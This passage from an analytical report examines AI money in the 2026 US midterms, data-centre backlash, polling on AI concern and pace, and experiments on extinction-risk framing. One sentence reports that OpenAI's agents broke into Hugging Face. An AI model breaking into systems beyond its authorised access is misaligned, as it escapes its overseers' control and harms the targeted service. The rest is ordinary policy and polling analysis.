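The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to the CNBC article. Their main dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws.

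Both networks are also small compared with the richest donors in technology. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections and that Fairshake spent $166 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, found that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mostly to help Republicans. Judged by election spending, the opponents of AI regulation belong to a considerably richer elite.

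### Lobbying, grants and fellowships

Companies also pay lobbyists to influence officials after an election. According to The Reform Compass, large technology companies, including OpenAI, hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. The number is hard to interpret because federal law requires companies to report their quarterly lobbying spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. For a company like Google, the total includes lobbying on taxes, privacy and antitrust.

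Philanthropy is an older source of money for AI safety. The biggest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. The Future of Life Institute has paid online creators to make content about AI risk.

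The fellowships are better evidence of elite influence than most of the campaign money. A congressional office with one AI specialist will probably ask that specialist which dangers deserve a hearing, and Wei's experts named agenda-setting far more often than donations. However, Congress has long accepted fellows paid by outside organisations such as scientific societies, and briefing a senator on AI risk does not give a fellow control over the senator's vote.

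Many of these philanthropic grants pay for technical research, so comparing their total with Leading the Future's $37.3 million would be misleading. A fair comparison would count only the grants for advocacy and would add the industry's lobbying, gifts to think tanks and funding of university laboratories to the $37.3 million, but nobody publishes all of those figures.

### The Bores race

The most expensive fight between the two networks was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on June 23, 2026. Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

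Leading the Future had little to fear from Bores's vote. White told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that one junior member was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI regulation. She thought the committees wanted to send a message to other candidates who might take a side. A state legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it could draw $8 million in attacks and $15 million in support.

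Most of the advertising by both networks in that season's primaries had little to do with AI, although an early advertisement against Bores attacked the "patchwork" of state AI laws. Political Bytes (2026) found that the advertisements in New York, Texas and North Carolina concentrated on subjects such as immigration and health care. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Its advertisement mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China", but not AI.

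The strategy makes sense if voters care more about immigration than about AI, but it makes the results weak evidence of what voters think of AI, since a Texan who voted for Gober because of that advertisement was not choosing between state and federal rules for frontier models.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence for the power of the industry's money, because his side had nearly twice as much and lost. The winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, observed that Leading the Future had not celebrated the result, which he took to mean that the group knew it wasn't responsible.

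The race may have hurt Leading the Future. After OpenAI employees reacted angrily, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. In Utah, Doug Fiefia attacked the AI super PACs during his primary campaign, and he won on the same day Bores lost.

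### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. With two races still undecided, NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 Public First backed. By that measure, the industry's side did better, 85% to 59%.

But most of Leading the Future's candidates were likely to win anyway. Suppose a committee supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance (these percentages are invented). It can expect about 41 wins, 38 from the first group and three from the second, even if its advertisements never change a vote. A committee that picks harder races will have a worse record, although its spending may have had more effect.

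The networks mostly avoided hard races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In Oklahoma's Senate primary, both Public First and Leading the Future supported Kevin Hern, whom Fox News called the front-runner (*Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). If he won, each network could list him as a success.

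White, in *Election results*, examined spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups in the primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of their dollars went to the winning side. They lost more often where they spent heavily, presumably because candidates who are certain to win need little help.

In the closest general-election races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan reports. The largest loss was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat. Graham might have lost by more without the money.

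Public First's winning candidates include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Both will enter the House. But its money did not always help the left. It spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who narrowly survived a primary challenge from the progressive Nida Allam.

Donors also have no guarantee that the politicians they help elect will do what they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who was elected governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. A study of donors' influence would have to compare the votes of supported and unsupported members with similar views in the new Congress, and it would still miss bills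 that members were afraid to introduce.

Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the industry may need only 41 senators to block a bill. Alex Jacquez of the progressive Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the super PACs, and the advertisements on data centres gave members some reason to do so.

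### Data centres, jobs and extinction

Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted after accusing him of giving $2.5 billion to billionaires and out-of-state companies. Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium on new data centres, won the governorship of Texas.

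These messages were mainly about electricity bills, water and tax breaks, and let candidates blame technology companies for the cost of living. Jobs were part of the same complaint. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were angrier about feeling that the world was slipping out of their control than about any one thing AI was doing.

Extinction was a smaller theme, but at least one winner used it in a populist argument. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own technology could end humanity. Unlike Vance and The Dossier, Ossoff took these warnings seriously, and he blamed the executives for the danger.

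The Republicans' own message was that America must beat China. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that this message "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to. Some Republicans changed sides on AI instead. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promoted his state as a centre of AI development, promised to stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost to Hinojosa.

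### What voters said

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters considered data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. About three-quarters would oppose one in their community. Voters also sided against data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This result is compatible with the data centre finding, because a voter can call data centres a major factor and still name prices when asked for the main reason. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

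It is harder to say whether data centres changed the result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted predominantly Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll. The poll was for Climate Power, which campaigns on the subject.

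Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

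Newsweek's own evidence is weaker. The magazine rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans (87%) as "boosters" of AI and concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. That conclusion also depends on the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If that share was also 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans.

The election was also not a vote for slowing AI to prevent a catastrophe. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, but "harm" can mean a lost job or a higher electricity bill. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment when explaining their opposition to data centres, and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies that make it.

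## Opinion polls and the change in party attitudes

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but by 2026 Democrats worried more. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, has asked American adults every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the shares who were more concerned, and each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

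| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 49% | 56% | Democrats +7 |

The partisan gap in concern about AI has swung by 21 points since 2021, as concern rose by 25 points among Democrats and only 4 among Republicans. Since 2023, Democrats' concern has risen by 10 points and Republicans' has fallen by 10, so the country as a whole grew no more worried about AI in the three years when "doomer" became a political insult.

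The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. Those who stopped being mainly worried moved to the "equally concerned and excited" group, which grew from 31% to 40%.

Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderates in either party.

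People may worry more about a new technology when the other party runs the government. Republicans were the more concerned party in every survey while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats have been since Trump returned to office. In a January 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 57% of "MAGA supporters" had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters. But Democrats' concern rose 15 points between 2022 and 2023, under their own president, and the gap between the parties began to narrow before Biden left office.

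Cues from party leaders are another possible cause, since the people whose views changed most are probably those who follow their leaders most closely. Liberals could also have grown suspicious on their own after watching technology executives ally themselves with Trump, and only an experiment could distinguish between these two explanations.

Some of the change could also come from people leaving a party without changing their minds. If 59 of every 100 Republicans were mainly concerned in 2023 and ten of those 59 then left, 49 of the remaining 90 would be concerned, or 54%. That would explain about half of the fall. But a tenth of its supporters is a lot for a party to lose, and conservatives, whose answers changed most, are probably the Republicans least likely to leave.

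Expectations about work reversed in the same way. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%. Democrats also worry more about their own jobs. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were at least somewhat worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. More of the Republicans were not working, but the gap is wider among people with jobs, at about 51% to 31%.

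Worrying about AI is different from wanting the government to regulate it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and again in 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. In 2023, Republican officials were still 16 points less likely than Democratic officials to want regulation, although Republicans in the general public were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be worried. Officials in the two parties expected similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about what the government should do.

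### Whether AI is moving too fast

Questions about the speed of AI development are more relevant to slowdown proposals. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

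Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Most Republicans held this view in the same month that their president said he wanted AI to go faster. The 22-point gap between the parties was three times the one Pew found in June on general concern about AI.

Republicans and Democrats agreed more about goals. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about China and economic growth, and Democrats cared more about the environment. Trump's main argument against a slowdown, competition with China,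 therefore concerns a goal that fewer than half of Americans consider extremely or very important, though Republicans are more likely to do so.

Questions like these are easy to agree with because respondents don't have to give anything up. They can call human control, jobs, growth, innovation, the environment and competition with China all extremely important, but a government that slows AI down has to trade some of them against others.

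When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between two approaches to AI, eight in ten preferred a careful one that would manage its risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the January poll, six weeks later, a smaller majority of six in ten said the use of AI was moving too fast.

Support for caution probably did not fall 20 points between December and January, because the answer choices were different. In December the only alternative to care was a race, so voters who were content with the current pace could easily choose care. In January they could say the pace was about right, and three in ten did. About 60% is therefore the better estimate of how many voters thought AI was moving too fast, since the 80% who wanted care include many who thought AI was already being developed carefully.

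Fox's January figure is close to AP-NORC's 64% in September, although Fox asked registered voters about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked all adults about its development. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the head of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down. A comparison of the polls gives no sign that these events changed many minds.

Neither question named a policy. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette study that came closer, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Sanders and Casar's bill targets superintelligent AI too, but a voter can oppose building it without supporting the bill's prison sentences or its pause on models above 10²⁵ operations.

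Broader questions get larger majorities. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI "guardrails" (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). "Guardrails" could mean a disclosure law like SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, or a national halt, which would greatly harm Anthropic's business.

Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) reports that 61% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll opposed building data centres, but 56% of those opponents wanted limits rather than a total ban. At most 44% of the opponents, or about 27% of all voters, could therefore have preferred a ban.

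### Which party people trust on AI

Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that 42% of voters in the same New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Two weeks later, the largest group in the AP-NORC poll, 39%, trusted neither party.

The two results are compatible because the pollsters gave respondents different answers to choose from. Other polls from 2026 show the same effect, including one by NBC News (article reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) and an April poll by Fox News (2026).

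| Poll | Who answered | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers | Named a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February 27 to March 3 | Registered voters | 19% | 20% | Neither 33%, about the same 24% | 39% |
| Fox News, April 17 to 20 | Registered voters | 51% | 46% | Almost none | 97% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 8 to 13 | Likely voters | 40% | 42% | 18% chose neither party | 82% |
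| AP-NORC, September 24 to 28 | Adults | 23% | 21% | Neither 39%, both equally nearly 20% | 44% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 29 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | No difference 13%, no opinion 16% | 71% |

When people could easily answer "neither" or "about the same", fewer than half named a party. In *Party Handling of Issues*, a YouGov poll of adult citizens, 18% chose Democrats and 20% Republicans, while 30% thought the parties were about the same and 33% were not sure. Far more people named a party to Quinnipiac, whose interviewers recorded "no difference" only if a voter volunteered it.

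In the New York Times/Siena poll, 18% of voters chose neither party on AI, compared with 6% on the cost of living. On immigration, Fox 5 NY's *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink* (2026) gives a split of 52% to 45%, which leaves 3%. Many voters who favoured a party on other issues had no preference on AI.

The Republican lead of 2 points was also too small to rely on. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points for a single percentage but about 5 points for the lead, because one party's gain is often the other's loss. Democrats could therefore have been ahead by as much as 3 points.

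The same voters favoured Democrats for Congress by about 9 points, so the sample was not especially Republican. Their answers on AI differed widely by age and sex. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and by 14 among men, but trailed by 32 among voters under 30 and by 6 among women.

Democrats led by 13 points in the Quinnipiac poll, a lead that answer options do not explain. Trump spoke out against AI regulation on September 14, a day after the New York Times/Siena interviews ended and before the Quinnipiac poll came out. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on September 22, also gave Democrats a significant advantage and found that nearly two-thirds of voters favoured government regulation. Trump's statement may have hurt his party. But the parties were almost level in AP-NORC's interviews later in the month, so the wording or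 sampling error may matter more.

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI in any of these polls, except where respondents had few other answers to choose from. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda et al., 2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better.

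AP-NORC also found that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. His overall job approval was similar, at 34% in Pew's July poll, so many respondents may have been judging Trump rather than his AI policy.

### Whether worry about AI is an elite opinion

Fox and AP-NORC polls found majorities for a slower or more careful approach to AI, so fear of AI is not limited to a privileged few. The charge of elitism could still be partly right if those majorities came mainly from wealthy and highly educated people.

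Answers to the questions about pace show little sign of that. Fox News's account of the January poll listed women, white voters, people aged 65 and over, and Democrats as the most likely to say that AI was moving too fast, and mentioned no difference by income or education. In the April poll, women without a college degree were among the groups with the most unfavourable views of AI, at 60%. Poorer households were also more pessimistic than richer ones in the Quinnipiac poll that Gyauch-Lewis and Moran cited.

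Other questions produced different results. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed data centres, compared with 72% of college graduates and 37% of those with a high school education. Party preference probably explains some of this difference. In Pew's July poll, voters with graduate degrees preferred Democrats for Congress by 59% to 29%, while those who had never attended college preferred Republicans by 41% to 31%. Still, a 42-point gap is too large to dismiss, and it gives some support to the view that the campaign against data centres appeals most to educated people.

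Better-off voters were also more likely to expect AI to increase inequality. In Fox's December poll, 49% of those earning at least $50,000 thought it would widen the income gap over the next five years, compared with 37% of those earning less. The poll did not establish why, but people on low incomes might expect AI to hurt office workers more than themselves, or they might know less about it. When the Siena Research Institute (2026) surveyed 810 New York State residents in March, 63% of those with incomes below $50,000 were familiar with AI, compared with 78% of those above $100,000.

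Age does not consistently predict opinion on the pace of AI development. Voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful approach in Fox's December poll, but less likely to say in January that AI was moving too fast. In September, AP-NORC found young people more worried about speed than people over 60. Views of AI in general differ more clearly by age. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 53% of people aged 18 to 29 had a negative view of AI and 9% a positive one, compared with 32% and 21% of people aged 65 and over. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic.

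Unfamiliarity with AI explains only part of this negativity. In the Annenberg survey, 46% of people who did not use AI viewed it negatively, compared with 34% of heavy users, but only 23% of heavy users viewed it positively. In Fox's January poll, 45% of young voters said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them. Many young people apparently find AI useful but still dislike it, as many do with social media.

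The public comes closest to both kinds of populist in its suspicion of technology companies. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters in December 2025. Common Dreams reported that 81% of Democrats, 81% of independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have "too much influence over AI policy". Only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted the companies to give enough priority to safety.

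Demand Progress campaigns against the industry, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, so these figures may be too high. But *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) also reported that most voters do not trust AI companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

This distrust does not clearly help either side. Vance could cite the 74% of Republicans to support his warning about a Trojan horse, and Sanders could cite the same figure to support limits on the companies. The question did not establish whether respondents thought companies were using their influence to obtain regulation or to prevent it. The low trust on safety suggests they thought companies were trying to prevent it, since someone who believes that OpenAI neglects safety has little reason to fear that it will make the rules too strict.

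Voters' distrust of the technology industry also depends on the question. When Fox asked in December who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the industry, slightly more than chose state governments (26%) or Congress (24%). Another 11% chose the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. Many voters probably disliked every choice and picked the one they thought understood the technology. Women and younger voters were among the most cautious about AI, but they were also among those who preferred that the industry oversee itself.

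### Competition, income and state power

Pollsters have asked repeatedly about jobs, data centres and the speed of AI development, but seldom about parts of the access and competition agenda such as open-weight models, public computing or a public share in AI companies. Khanna and the AI Now Institute may be right that voters want these things, but opposition to data centres is not evidence that they do.

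The survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues is more informative, although it is several years old and covers politicians instead of voters. When asked which federal policies would be beneficial in response to AI, the officials gave these answers:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% in favour |
| Retraining for workers | 76% in favour |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 72% in favour |
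| Stronger antitrust rules | 58% in favour |
| Universal basic income | 24% in favour, 58% against |

Majorities of these officials supported both safety rules and antitrust, so they did not regard the two as alternatives. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans to both, and to higher corporate taxes and a stronger safety net. Almost half of the officials (48%) expected AI to reduce the number of local jobs, but basic income was the only proposal that a majority rejected. People who expect AI to destroy jobs therefore cannot be assumed to support basic income. Khanna's data dividend would be a smaller payment with a different justification, and the survey did not cover it.

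30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Voters have less reason than officials to study the subject, so their answers on unfamiliar policies are probably less firm. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52% of adults preferred that the federal government regulate AI, 15% preferred the states, and a third were not sure. Preemption of state AI laws was by then one of the largest disputes over AI in Congress, and the super PACs were spending millions of dollars on it.

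The Demand Progress poll found firmer opposition to preemption. More than 60% of Democrats and independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat who voted to stop states from regulating AI. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a person can want the federal government to take the lead and still object to stopping the states while it does nothing.

Opinions about data centres are firmer, but they also depend on the answers a survey offers. In early 2026, 49% of adults told Annenberg that they opposed new data centres in their area, and 30% chose "neither". In the August survey that Talking Points Memo described, 65% were opposed, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Opposition probably grew over the summer, but the "neither" option in the earlier survey may account for some of the difference.

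The New York Times/Siena poll also found that Democrats and Republicans opposed data centres for different reasons. Among opponents, Democrats mentioned the environment almost twice as often as Republicans did, while Republicans were more likely to say they distrusted AI in general. For some conservatives, a local data centre may be the only part of the AI industry they have a chance to stop.

### How much AI matters to votes

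Few voters have chosen a candidate mainly because they worry about AI. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of voters called AI the country's biggest issue and 4% ranked it first or second, while 45% ranked the cost of living first or second. In a New York Times/Siena poll in September, fewer than 1% of respondents said AI or data centres would be the most important issue in their vote, even as Coxon's warning was spreading across social media.

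Nevertheless, 49% of adults in Pew's July survey were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 54% who were very concerned about the price of electricity and 18% about the stock market.

The polls published after the election focused on data centres and did little to measure support for slowing AI itself. Mills reported that Cygnal's respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, as well as on health insurers and drug companies. A crackdown on drug companies usually means lower prices rather than fewer drugs, so their answer does not show whether voters wanted fewer AI models, cheaper electricity or higher taxes on AI companies.

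Unlike poll respondents, voters on local ballot measures were making real decisions. They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions, although the New York Times/Siena poll had found a 28-point gap between the parties on data centres. Ballot measures usually carry no party label, which may have made it easier for Republicans to vote against a project that Trump supported.

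But the places that held these votes were not typical of the country. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Someone who wants to require county approval for a building near a school may have no opinion about superintelligence.

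## Experiments on how the framing of AI risk affects opinion

A poll can show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but not whether Amodei's warnings contributed to that opinion. People may read warnings about AI because they are already worried. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 2,000 people and give an article about extinction to those who get heads. On average, the two groups will be alike in age, party and earlier opinions. If 60% of the readers and 52% of the others then support a pause, the article probably caused the difference.

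### Extinction headlines and present harms

One accusation in this dispute is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments ran from February to June 2024 and had 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American.

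Three groups each read five news headlines with short summaries. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to human existence, another's described its present harms, and the third's its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not vary between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

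These are the effects of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines:

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
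| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would usually pass the ordinary 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. The asterisks mark the effects that remained significant after the adjustment.

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Concern about present harms rose in Study 1, which is evidence against the charge that the headlines were a distraction. The only evidence for that charge is a drop in concern of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). Study 3, which was larger, did not replicate it, and its published figures suggest that a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Study 2 was the only one with British participants,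 so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

This is fairly good evidence that ordinary readers still care about biased software after hearing about extinction. But Lennard accused the industry of using talk of extinction to avoid dealing with the damage it does, and a survey of readers cannot test that. Participants can give both dangers the highest rating, but a Senate committee has limited time to divide between superintelligence and hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

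### Safety or innovation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports another experiment, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. Each participant saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose between the two in each pair. The experiment randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, whether the government or technology firms would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

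Americans were 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They were only 2.8 points less likely to choose one if technology firms wrote the rule instead of the government, and making the rule international instead of national had no measurable effect. On these estimates, Americans would choose a national safety rule written by the government about 60% of the time, and a national innovation rule written by technology firms about 40% of the time.

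The small penalty for technology firms is surprising, since large majorities in both parties told Demand Progress that these companies had too much influence over AI policy. Many Americans may distrust the government almost as much as they distrust the companies. The result fits the Fox News poll in which slightly more voters chose the industry than Congress to oversee AI.

Participants read a short account of AI's benefits and risks before each set of choices, which makes this a fairer test than a poll question that mentions only the dangers. But they did not have to decide how much innovation to give up, and none of the proposals mentioned a slowdown. A participant who chose "safety" might have wanted a disclosure law like SB 53 or the complete ban that Sanders proposes.

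Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between political ideology and support for regulating AI. Republicans and Democrats may still differ on the issue. The researchers did not ask about party, and they measured ideology with three economic questions, about income equality, public ownership of business, and whether governments should provide for people. A Trump supporter with moderate views on all three would count as a centrist. The test also pooled seven countries, and Americans made up only 14% of the sample. If left and right differed by 20 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the pooled gap would be about three points.

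American surveys suggest the partisan gap depends on the question. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg survey of 1,330 adult citizens in which about two-thirds thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties. In a University of Maryland survey, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), majorities in both parties supported five proposals before Congress, although respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation. But Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between the parties when it asked about the speed of AI.

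Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison of elites with everyone else bears more directly on the charge of elitism. They defined elites as highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. A focus on safety raised a proposal's chances by 8.5 points less among elites than among people with none of these advantages. This seems to contradict the idea that safety is an elite preference.

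However, part of the gap may be a difference between countries. The elite group probably includes many Indian and Chinese participants, because 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese participants in the sample had high incomes, compared with 13% of Americans. The overall preference for safety was weakest in those two countries. Richer and better-educated participants were also more likely to agree that AI needs regulation, so these results do not clearly favour either side.

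### An evening at Harvard

Before-and-after surveys are a weaker way to measure persuasion. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising some counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

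Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at the beginning and end of the event to estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

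About 180 people came. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys that used the same wording.

The study had no control group, so we cannot tell whether Soares's arguments or something else raised the estimates. People may report more worry after an hour with a speaker who expects the worst, especially when they guess what the survey is for. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The article reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift, but this is evidence only that estimates rose, not of why. Kestin and Soares could have learned more by asking a random half of the audience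 for their estimates before the talk and the other half afterwards.

### Which dangers move people to act

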